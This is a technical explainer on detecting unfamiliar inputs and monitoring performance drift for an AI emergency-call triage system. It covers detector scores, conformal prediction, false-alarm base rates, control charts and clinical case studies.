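Detecting unfamiliar inputs is an imperfect way to catch errors, because a model can get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that recognises animals and vehicles on brightened images. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original test images, 80.4% at twice the brightness and 37.9% at four times. A detector that rejected every image at twice the brightness would discard about four correct answers for each error it prevented. It would also miss the errors on the original images, which look like the training data.

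The 40 emergencies that the call system missed in testing were by definition within the tested range, so most of the 2 misses a day would still happen even with a perfect detector of unfamiliar calls.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge detectors by the errors they catch. That is the right measure for safety, but an operational limit also marks where the provider's evidence ends. Even if the system scores one whispered call correctly, the provider still has no basis for claiming that it will score the next one correctly.

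### Scores from the model's output

A classifier first computes a raw number, or logit, *z* for each category. The softmax formula turns these numbers into values that add up to 1:

*p*(*c*) = exp(*z*_c) / Σ_k exp(*z*_k)

The simplest detector flags an input when the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it is still competitive on some benchmarks.

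Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Suppose one call has logits of 3 for "life-threatening" and 0 for "other", and a second call has 13 and 10. Both get a maximum softmax probability of 95.3%. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2020, keeps the difference:

*E* = −ln Σ_k exp(*z*_k)

The first call has an energy of −3.05 and the second −13.05. The method treats higher energy as a sign that a call is unfamiliar, so a suitable threshold would flag only the first call. This works if unfamiliar calls tend to produce small logits, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they do.

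Several models together can separate two kinds of uncertainty. If five models all give a call a 50% chance of being life-threatening, the call itself is probably ambiguous. If half of a larger group say 95% and the other half 5%, the average is again 50%, but the models disagree, which suggests that the training data didn't settle the matter. Information theory measures the difference:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + disagreement

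In both cases the total is 1 bit. Disagreement contributes nothing in the first case and about 0.71 bits in the second.

### Distances inside the network

Other detectors use the values that the network computes just before its final output. These values form a list of numbers *h*(*x*), which works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions. The Mahalanobis detector, from 2018, measures how far a new input lies from the average position *μ*_c of each category and takes the smallest result:

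*M*(*x*) = min_c (*h*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − *μ*_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the training examples spread around their averages. It gives a deviation more weight in directions where the examples vary little. In one dimension, a deviation of 2 gives a score of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 4, but 16 if it is 0.5.

The method assumes that each category forms a roughly elliptical cloud, which may not be true of real data. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption by measuring how far an input is from its closest training examples, for instance the tenth closest. But the provider then has to store positions for many training examples and update them when the model changes. For emergency calls, those positions come from recordings that contain health data.

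### Conformal prediction and the assumption behind it

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. It doesn't detect unfamiliar inputs directly. The provider takes *n* calls with known outcomes that it didn't use for training, and for each one computes how poorly the model's output fits the true category, such as 1 minus the softmax value for that category. For *n* = 1,000 and an error rate *α* of 5%, the provider sets the threshold at the 951st smallest of these numbers, because 0.95 × 1,001 rounds up to 951.

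For a new call, the set includes every category whose number is at or below the threshold. If it contains exactly one category, the system shows that mark, and otherwise it shows "not assessed". *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the guarantee:

1 − *α* ≤ P(the set contains the true category) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)

In the example, the probability is between 95% and 95.1%. The upper bound also requires that no two numbers are equal.

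This guarantee is an average over all calls. If the sets were right for all 950 non-urgent calls a day and wrong for all 50 life-threatening ones, they would still be right 95% of the time. The provider should therefore calibrate separately on life-threatening calls so that the guarantee holds for them too.

The guarantee also needs the old and new calls to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new call must be like another random draw from the calls used for calibration, so the guarantee can fail for the unfamiliar calls that the provider worries about most. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) warns that conformal prediction isn't necessarily robust to changes in the data, even though textbooks often describe it as "distribution-free".

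A provider can partly correct for a known change in inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights the calibration examples by how much more or less common such inputs have become. If noisy calls made up 20% of the calibration set but make up 40% at a new control centre, each noisy call gets a weight of 2 and each clear one 0.75. This method can't correct for a language that never occurred in the calibration set, because there are no examples to weight. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives recent examples more weight, which reduces the loss of coverage under gradual change but can't correct for a sudden change in advance.

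Conformal prediction can also set a detector's alarm threshold. If the provider ranks the detector's scores for 1,000 familiar calls and puts the threshold at the 951st, a new familiar call has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm. The method does not guarantee what share of unfamiliar calls the detector will catch.

### Benchmark results for obvious and subtle differences

Researchers distinguish "far" inputs, which are obviously unlike the training data, from "near" ones, which closely resemble it. For a model trained on certain breeds of cats and dogs, a house would be a far input and an unseen breed would be a near one.

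The table gives each detector's AUC, which is how often it ranks an unfamiliar input above a familiar one. Chance is 50%. The results for everyday photos come from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) and use ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on tissue samples, surgical video and brain scans.

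| Detector | Photos, obvious | Photos, subtle | Medical images, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.2% | 76.0% | 53.2% |
| Energy | not reported | not reported | 48.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.3% | 55.4% | 78.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.2% | 71.1% | 71.6% |
| SCALE (adjusts internal values) | 96.5% | 81.4% | 59.7% |
| ViM (combines distance and output) | 92.7% | 72.1% | 80.7% |

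The best detector for photos was mediocre on medical images, where the Mahalanobis detector did much better than it had on photos. A provider choosing a detector for emergency calls therefore has to test detectors on such calls rather than rely on a ranking of photo results.

Part of the gap between obvious and subtle inputs comes from how researchers built the benchmark. For ImageNet, they sorted the foreign datasets by how hard they were to detect, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). On CIFAR-100, a smaller collection sorted by similarity, softmax did slightly worse on the obvious inputs (77.8%) than on the subtle ones (80.3%). Newer detectors that combine images and text show a clearer gap even on CIFAR-100. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUC of 99.97% for handwritten digits but 84.2% for photos from a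 related collection.

A detector can miss an input that looks obviously foreign to a person. In the surgical benchmark, the model was trained to recognise instruments in gall bladder operations. Softmax confidence had an AUC of only 32.5% for detecting images of bowel polyps and eye surgery, so the model was usually more confident about those than about familiar images. When it labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from robotic surgery on pigs.

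The highest medical result, 96.1%, came from a Mahalanobis variant that combines several layers of the network. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading because the variant mostly detected differences in equipment and colouring. It performed poorly when tissue came from the same scanner and laboratory and only the type of cancer differed. A similar detector for emergency calls might flag calls from a new telephone exchange but miss a new kind of emergency.

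### Can a system learn to recognise what it has never seen?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a conference paper from 2022 that examined this question mathematically. They ask whether an algorithm *A* that sees only *n* familiar examples can approach the best available detector as *n* grows. If *R* is the expected loss on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, the requirement is:

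E[*R*(*A*) − min *R*] ≤ *ε*(*n*), where *ε*(*n*) → 0

The paper proves that, in general, no algorithm can meet this requirement for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. One obstacle is overlap between the two kinds of data. If the same recording could come from an ordinary call or a faulty handset, the better decision depends on how common faulty handsets are, which familiar recordings don't show. Even without overlap, the paper proves that success is impossible under certain conditions.

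The theory also shows that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data. For standard fully connected networks and groups that don't overlap, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital recordings meet that condition, but there are so many possible recordings that the result is little help in predicting how a detector trained on a realistic number of calls would perform. Fang and colleagues recommend using different algorithms for different situations instead of expecting one detector to work everywhere. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), for example, some methods were best at finding air bubbles and other obviously foreign objects, while others were better with similar species.

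Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors don't measure whether an input came from a different source than the training data. Distance methods measure whether the input produces unusual internal values, and output methods measure how uncertain the model's classification is. A model can learn to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart without learning what separates cats from dogs. When the researchers tested such a model on images of dogs, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The call system might likewise miss the difference between a whisper and calm speech if that difference didn't help it sort the training calls.

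The paper also examines the usual remedies. Combining distance and output scores helped only on some datasets. Training the model to give low-confidence outputs for a collection of foreign images reduced its accuracy on altered but recognisable images by more than 10%. The outputs of a group of models become more similar as familiar data accumulate, so differences between them become less useful as a warning. An extra "anything else" category works only if the foreign examples used in training resemble those that arrive later. Detection improved slowly as models grew larger. Estimating an input's probability is also inadequate, because detection depends on how much more probable the input would be under some other source.

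This objection matters less for safety when the model is unsure about a familiar call, because handing the call over may still be sensible. Confident errors are the main problem, since uncertainty can't reveal them. A check on the raw recording offers some protection because it doesn't depend on what the model learned. A provider can also collect examples of a specific danger, such as whispering, and train a separate detector for it. This brings the "anything else" category closer to the conditions in which it works, but it doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

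### Fifty-eight alarms a day

When unfamiliar calls are rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good. Simple rules already cover noisy lines and foreign languages, so suppose that 10 of the 1,000 daily calls lie outside the limits in other ways. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It raises 9 real alarms and 49.5 false ones, about 58 in total, so only about 15% are real. If *π* is the share of calls outside the limits, the general formula is:

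share of real alarms = *π* × detection rate / [*π* × detection rate + (1 − *π*) × false-alarm rate]

A supplier's figure for the share of real alarms therefore means little without *π*. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), 100% and 91% of a detector's alarms were real on two datasets where most items were genuine cases. On a third dataset, where only 10.5% of items were genuine cases, the share fell to 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by the formula.

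The assumed detector is also better than most. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar calls follow bell curves of equal width, its rates correspond to an AUC of about 98%. The best result in the table for subtly different photos is an AUC of 81%. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with that AUC would catch only about 35% of the unfamiliar calls and raise 53 alarms a day, 3 or 4 of them real. Li and colleagues found similar results when they tested 14 image models directly. On average, output-based scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar images when they wrongly flagged 5% of familiar ones.

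The provider could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. If the detection rate stayed at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real. But on the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that strict would lower the detection rate to about 71%, so the system would miss about 3 of the 10 unfamiliar calls.

Staff would face an alarm about every 25 minutes, day and night, and roughly five out of six would be false, so staff may learn to ignore them. A trial in Copenhagen is a close parallel, although its alarms were for cardiac arrest rather than unfamiliar calls. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, used a model that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers. Of 169,049 calls, 0.7% were cardiac arrests that qualified for the analysis. The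 model identified 85.0% of these, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers, but only 17.8% of its alerts were correct.

The researchers showed the alerts to dispatchers in a random half of the cases. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that chance could explain. They would have recognised 22 more arrests if they had followed every alert. The trial shows that a sensitive alarm can fail to change what people do, although dispatchers were already recognising most of the arrests in this group, and the trial didn't establish that false alarms made them hold back from acting on alerts.

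### What should happen after an alarm?

When a system detects an input outside its tested range, it can refuse to give a result, warn the user, or hand the decision to a person. The right choice depends on how much time there is and who can take over. A bank can refuse to score an unusual loan application and have an employee look at it the next day. An emergency call can't wait, so the system has to either warn the user or hand the decision to a person.

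The system can keep its mark and show the call-taker a warning not to rely on it. This is quick, but people may still follow the mark. Handing the call over to the call-taker replaces the mark with "not assessed", which also discards correct results. If 50 in every 1,000 calls are life-threatening emergencies, about 2.5 of the 49.5 false alarms a day would involve such emergencies. The system would have caught 96% of these, while the provider assumes that call-takers catch 92%. Handing these calls over would therefore add about 0.1 missed emergencies a day, or 36 a year.

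The 9 real alarms have to make up for this loss. If emergencies are as common among them as among other calls, handing over reduces total misses only if the system would have caught fewer than about 70% of these emergencies. If half of the unfamiliar calls were emergencies, the threshold would be about 90%. The provider has no test results for unfamiliar calls, so it can't be sure whether handing them over reduces misses.

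The provider can avoid most of the loss by replacing only the mark "other" with "not assessed" and keeping unfamiliar calls that the system marks as life-threatening at the front of the queue. False alarms then create extra work, but an emergency that the system has recognised keeps its priority. Sending all 58 flagged calls to the front would be simpler, but about 56 of them would not be emergencies and would delay the 50 callers who need help most urgently.

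Hodge and colleagues recommend planning before deployment how to respond to an alarm, including what to do immediately, how to assess the alarm's impact and how to correct its cause. At the control centre, the call-taker would set the priority at once, and someone else could find out later why the call looked unfamiliar.

### What to record about a detector

The register of limits has a field for the means of detection, but a statistical detector needs a more detailed entry. The example entry below uses invented test figures that match the calculation above.

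| Item | Entry for the call system |
|---|---|
| What counts as outside | Whispered speech; other calls whose sound differs from the training recordings |
| Threshold | The 951st of 1,000 ranked scores for familiar calls, with detector version and date |
| Detection rate | 180 of 200 whispered calls, or 90% (95% interval: 85.1% to 93.4%); unknown for other unfamiliar calls |
| False-alarm rate | 100 of 2,000 familiar calls, or 5% (95% interval: 4.1% to 6.0%) |
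| Test data | Whispered calls by actors; familiar calls from named control centres, not used to set the threshold |
| Expected alarms | About 58 a day, 9 of them real, if 10 of 1,000 calls lie outside the limits |
| Fallback | "Not assessed" replaces "other"; a life-threatening mark stays; call-taker sets the priority |
| Known to miss | Short whispers: 14 of the 20 missed calls contained less than five seconds of whispering |

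The 90% detection rate applies only to whispering by actors. The provider shouldn't present it as the rate for unfamiliar calls in general, because nobody can collect a representative sample of calls that nobody anticipated. The expected number of real alarms is therefore the least reliable figure in the entry, and the provider should correct it once call-takers have reviewed enough alarms.

It should also write the rates out in words, because the abbreviation FPR95 has two opposite meanings. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), it is the share of normal inputs that trigger a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the unusual ones. Li and colleagues use it for the share of unusual inputs that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of the normal ones. A control centre that confused the two could expect many false alarms when the real problem was unusual calls that the detector missed.

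## How is declining performance detected when true outcomes arrive late?

A detector for unfamiliar inputs checks one call at a time, but a system can get worse while every call still looks ordinary. Performance drift is a change over time, usually a decline, in how well a deployed system performs. The direct way to detect it is to compare the system's marks with what was wrong with the patients. The control centre learns that from hospitals days or weeks later, and for some callers it never does. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems at a large healthcare organisation. The shortest typical delay was one to three days, for transfers to intensive care, and the longest was two to eight weeks, for a confirmed diagnosis. A provider therefore has to combine evidence about errors, which arrives late, with evidence about inputs, which is available sooner.

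### What can change

Let *X* be the input, such as the recording of a call, and *Y* the true outcome, "life-threatening" or "other". Their joint probability splits in two ways:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*Y* | *X*) P(*X*) = P(*X* | *Y*) P(*Y*)

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, a paper on a software library for analysing such changes, define three kinds of shift by the part that changes:

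- **Covariate shift:** P(*X*) changes and P(*Y* | *X*) stays the same. More people call from cars on hands-free phones, but a call with given words and sounds is as likely to be life-threatening as before.
- **Prior shift, or label shift:** P(*Y*) changes and P(*X* | *Y*) stays the same. In a heatwave, life-threatening calls rise from 50 to 70 a day, but each kind of call sounds as it always did.
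- **Concept shift:** P(*Y* | *X*) changes. A contaminated drug comes into circulation, and "he's very sleepy", which used to be harmless in most calls, now often means that someone is barely breathing.

A pure prior shift leaves sensitivity at 96%, but the system then misses 2.8 calls a day instead of 2. A covariate shift lowers sensitivity only if the new inputs are harder for the model. Concept shift is the most dangerous of the three because the recordings can sound exactly as before. In practice, these shifts often occur together. Ferri, Lomonaco and colleagues found evidence of all three in records of real emergency medical calls (*Deep continual learning for medical call incidents text classification*).

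Equipment can change the inputs overnight, for instance when a new telephone exchange compresses sound more strongly. Users change them more slowly. Call-takers who notice that the system reacts to certain words may start repeating those words to callers. They may also stop correcting calls wrongly marked "other", which harms callers even if the system's own sensitivity stays the same. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a proposed compliance framework, therefore includes monitoring how often physicians override the algorithm.

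### When the system's outputs shape its later data

A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs influence the data it later receives, or the data people use to judge it. Under Article 15(4) of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any loops that remain. The call system doesn't learn after release, so this duty doesn't apply to it directly, but a loop can still distort its monitoring.

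Suppose call-takers assign a final priority code after seeing the system's mark, and the provider treats that code as the true outcome. If they code one of the 2 missed emergencies a day as "other", the measured sensitivity is 48 out of 49, or 98%. A correct mark can also look like a false alarm if the ambulance arrives so early that the patient recovers quickly, because the hospital may then record nothing serious. Training the next version on such records would teach it to repeat the errors. To avoid this, reviewers should judge calls without seeing the mark and classify the patient's condition at the time of the call.

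### Measuring performance on labelled calls

A labelled call is one whose true outcome the provider knows. To plan the monitoring, the provider can adapt the sample-size formula it used for testing. Here *b* is the baseline sensitivity, *a* is the lower value it wants to detect, and 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test:

*n* ≈ [(1.645√(*b*(1 − *b*)) + 0.84√(*a*(1 − *a*))) / (*b* − *a*)]²

For a fall from 96% to 92%, this gives about 190 life-threatening calls:

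[(1.645 × 0.196 + 0.84 × 0.271) / 0.04]² ≈ 190

At 50 such calls a day, the provider needs four days if it learns every outcome and 38 days if it learns one in ten. Smaller declines take much longer:

| Fall in sensitivity | Labelled life-threatening calls | Days if the provider learns every outcome | Days if it learns one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% to 90% | 90 | 2 | 18 |
| 96% to 92% | 190 | 4 | 38 |
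| 96% to 94% | 680 | 14 | 136 |
| 96% to 95% | 2,560 | 51 | 512 |

The provider would raise an alarm at 13 or more misses among 190 calls, compared with the 7.6 it expects at the baseline. Because the alarm threshold must be a whole number, the test has a 4.3% chance of a false alarm and a 76% chance of detecting the fall, slightly less than the planned 80%.

If hospitals take two weeks to report outcomes, the provider has to wait 52 days instead of 38 before it can run the test. At 92% sensitivity the system misses 4 calls a day instead of 2, so about 100 additional emergencies would go unrecognised in that time.

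The formula also assumes that the baseline is exact, but the 960 catches in 1,000 test calls are compatible with a true sensitivity of 94.6%. If that were the true sensitivity, the test would raise an alarm about 23% of the time even without any decline. A new control centre should therefore measure its own baseline early.

#### Which calls to label

The provider has to sample from all calls, because the missed emergencies are among those marked "other". If reviewers check a random 100 of the 1,000 daily calls, they find about 5 life-threatening ones a day and complete 3,800 reviews in 38 days. Checking only the calls marked as life-threatening would take less work but would never reveal a missed emergency.

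Outcomes that arrive without follow-up are rarely a random sample. For example, if sensitivity has fallen to 92%, the system might catch 46 emergencies a day and miss 4. If hospitals report outcomes for 90% of the patients in the priority queue but only 45% of the others, the provider hears of an average of 41.4 caught and 1.8 missed emergencies a day. It then calculates a sensitivity of 95.8% and overlooks the decline. The provider can correct the figure by dividing each count by its queue's reporting rate, provided that outcomes go missing at random within each queue.

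A fixed sampling scheme can also hide a decline when the population changes, as Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) warn in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. For example, the call system's provider might keep people who speak the local language with difficulty at 10% of its sample, which was their share in testing. If their real share grows to 30%, the sample will still show 96% when the true figure is about 92.4%.

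Automatic labelling could shorten the wait for true outcomes. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) examined whether several open-source language models together could supply reliable outcome labels for monitoring a clinical triage tool. These labels need checking too. Kore and colleagues point out that a change in the population can also affect the labelling method and hide a real decline.

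### Control charts and sequential tests

A provider that monitors a system for years tests it repeatedly. If it runs one test a week at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²), even if nothing changes.

A control chart plots each period's result against a limit, usually three standard deviations from the expected value. At 5 labelled emergencies a day, there are 150 in a month, and the provider expects the system to miss 6 of them, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The limit is 13.2, so 14 misses trigger an alarm. False alarms are rare, but if sensitivity fell to 92%, the chance of an alarm in any one month would be only about 31%.

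A cumulative sum chart is better at finding small, lasting declines because it accumulates evidence across calls. In one version, a score starts at 1. Each missed emergency multiplies it by 0.08/0.04 = 2, because a miss is twice as likely at 92% sensitivity as at 96%. Each caught emergency multiplies it by 0.92/0.96 = 0.958. If the score falls below 1, the provider resets it to 1 so that a long good record can't hide a new decline.

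With the alarm set at 50, standard approximations suggest that detecting a fall to 92% takes about 200 labelled calls on average, and that false alarms are on average more than 4,000 labelled calls apart. At 5 labelled calls a day, detection takes about 40 days and false alarms are more than two years apart. Testing separate blocks of 190 calls produces false alarms about as often, but usually takes longer to detect a decline because declines tend to begin in the middle of a block.

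Some sequential tests use the same score without the reset. If the true sensitivity is at least 96%, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the provider checks it. These tests suit a limited period, such as the first months at a new centre, but work poorly for permanent monitoring. After 1,000 results at 96%, the score is typically about 0.000002, and the system would have to run at 92% for about 800 more labelled calls to bring it back to 1.

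### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Inputs arrive without delay, so a provider can compare them every day. The population stability index, common in credit scoring, divides a variable into groups and compares each group's new share *p* with its old share *q*:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*)

Suppose call-takers record callers' ages in three groups, and the shares move from 20, 50 and 30% to 35, 45 and 20%:

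| Age group | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.084 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | −0.05 × ln(0.45/0.50) = 0.005 |
| Oldest | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.20/0.30) = 0.041 |
| **Total** | | | **0.13** |

By the usual convention, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reproduces, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and anything higher a substantial one. The 0.13 therefore signals a shift. It doesn't show whether the system got worse. If the same shares apply to life-threatening calls, the result depends on how well the system handles each group:

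- With 96% sensitivity in every group, the overall figure stays at 96%.
- With 90, 97 and 98.3% from youngest to oldest, it falls from 96% to 94.8%.
- With 98, 97 and 93%, it rises from 96% to about 96.6%.

The fixed thresholds also don't account for chance. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* notes that the proper critical values depend on the sample size and the number of groups. Under a large-sample approximation, with three groups and 1,000 calls in each period, chance alone would push the index above 0.012 in only 5% of comparisons, so 0.13 is a clear change. With ten groups and 100 calls in each period, the corresponding value is 0.34, so an index above 0.25 would not be unusual.

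The index becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period but not the other. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which Fernández-Narro and colleagues use, avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and always lies between 0 and 1. For the three age groups, it is about 0.15.

Recordings and images have too many properties for a table of groups, so providers use two-sample tests on numerical summaries. One common measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, converts each input *x* into a list of numbers *φ*(*x*) and compares the averages:

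MMD² = ‖mean *φ*(old inputs) − mean *φ*(new inputs)‖²

The software estimates how large a distance chance can produce by mixing the old and new inputs, dividing them at random into two groups and recalculating the distance. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) repeated this 999 times with 200 chest X-rays in each group. The p-value is (1 + *k*)/1,000, where *k* is the number of random divisions that give a distance at least as large as the one between the actual old and new inputs.

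These tests need many inputs. When Kore and colleagues gradually raised the share of male patients in chest X-ray data, samples of 500 images never produced a p-value below 0.1. With 4,000 images, the test became significant at a 40% increase. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it didn't detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%. A provider therefore can't assume that a test that detects changes in one group of callers will work as well for another.

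### Why accuracy without labels depends on assumptions

Some methods estimate performance from inputs and outputs alone. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, from 2018, works for a pure prior shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses the fact that the system's error rates within each category then stay the same. If *π* is the share of life-threatening calls and the system wrongly marks 10% of the others (an invented figure), the share of calls it marks is:

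*m* = 0.96*π* + 0.10(1 − *π*)

At *π* = 5%, the system marks 143 of 1,000 calls. If it begins to mark 160, the equation gives *π* ≈ 7%, or about 70 emergencies a day. About 42% of the marks would be correct, up from 34%.

A covariate shift could produce the same 160 marks. Suppose callers describe more of the symptoms that the system marks, but a marked call is as likely to be an emergency as before. There would then be only about 56 emergencies a day, and 34% of the marks would still be correct. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that even if a provider knows the change is either a covariate shift or a label shift, it can't always determine which from unlabelled data, and that the two can imply different error rates.

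The label-shift method also cannot detect a fall in sensitivity, because it assumes that sensitivity is still 96%.

Other methods rely on the model's confidence. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the provider can estimate sensitivity by dividing the sum of the scores for marked calls by the sum for all calls. With sums of 48 and 50, the estimate is 96%. This can work under covariate shift if the scores remain accurate for the new inputs, but it fails under concept shift, when the same score no longer corresponds to the same risk.

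A better formula cannot solve the problem. Suppose that on two days the control centre receives identical recordings and the system gives them identical marks, correctly marking 48 emergencies each day. On the first day, 2 of the calls marked "other" are also emergencies, so sensitivity is 48 out of 50, or 96%. On the second day, a new illness with vague symptoms is spreading and 6 of those calls are emergencies, so sensitivity is 48 out of 54, or 89%. Any method that uses only the recordings and marks must give the same estimate for both days, so it is wrong on at least one.

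*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* states that, without further assumptions, accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old labelled data and the new inputs together fix the new P(*Y* | *X*). *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar result for conformal prediction, finding that unlabelled data can't support a useful guarantee for each category, such as the life-threatening calls, if inputs and outcomes may both shift without restriction.

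Researchers have tried to use more defensible assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the outcome rate and a few input features to change together, and proves that performance is identifiable under its conditions. It also lists what other methods need, such as a known outcome rate or access to the inside of the model. A provider can check some of these conditions in advance, but can't verify from unlabelled calls that a symptom still means the same thing. Label-free estimates are therefore useful for deciding when to label more calls, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

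### Early cases: sepsis alerts and COVID-19

The Epic sepsis model performed much worse at the University of Michigan than in the developer's own results. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes this gap, which could be mistaken for drift, to how the developer defined sepsis. The developer counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model partly learned to predict what clinicians had already recognised. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the model identified only 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. The study measured no decline over time, but it shows that a baseline can't be interpreted without knowing how the outcome was defined.

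Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. It outperformed the original at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, even though each site had tuned the model on its own data. A single national baseline would have produced false alarms at some hospitals and missed declines at others.

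Kore and colleagues used a model that recognised 14 findings to study 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system from 2016 to 2020. The model's AUC barely changed when the COVID-19 pandemic began. A test that combined image summaries with the model's outputs detected the shift in the data, but with a delay. The model had no category for COVID-19, so a stable average over the existing categories was weak evidence that it still performed well. The labels also came from software that read radiologists' reports, which could have hidden some errors.

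### When inputs shift and performance holds, and the reverse

In 2023, monitoring at the Israeli health organisation Clalit showed a similar, seemingly harmless shift in the values of one blood test used by a model that predicts hospital admissions. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that the team reran the model at three-month intervals with and without a correction. It suggests that the effect was limited because the test carried little weight in the model, and warns that the same change in a more important input could have altered the scores.

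Badea and colleagues deliberately separated changes in a network's internal values from changes in its outputs. The last layer of a network computes its outputs as *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the list of internal values. Adding a change *δ* to *h* such that *Wδ* = 0 alters the internal values but not the outputs. In all six tests of this kind, the monitor of internal values raised an alarm although no prediction had changed, while the monitor of outputs raised none. In further tests with two other networks, the team shifted the outputs directly. The monitor of internal values missed all six changes, including four that made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The changes were artificial and the first two networks performed below the team's own quality threshold, but neither limitation affects the argument about the last layer, which is exact.

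Hospital records show the same mismatch on a larger scale. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined a model for predicting deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitoring detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. It did detect shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A change in how often staff order a test may thus matter more than an equipment upgrade that seems more worrying.

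Such harm can disappear in an overall average. It is hardest to find when nobody records the characteristic that defines the affected group. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes this problem in medical imaging. Similarly, if a control centre doesn't record which callers have language difficulties, it can't discover that the system has become worse for them.

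### How fast do deployed systems decline?

The newest field studies suggest that probabilities often become inaccurate before the ranking of patients does. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. The calibration slope summarises part of this. It is 1 in the ideal case, and below 1 when predictions are too extreme. Kopanitsa measured both properties over 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds:

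| System predicts | AUC: before release, months 0–5, later | Calibration slope: before release, months 0–5, later |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A provider that watched only the AUC would have seen almost no sign of decline for the first six months in three of the four systems. The call system could have the same problem because it compares each score with a fixed threshold. If all scores drifted downwards, it would miss more emergencies even if it still ranked every call correctly.

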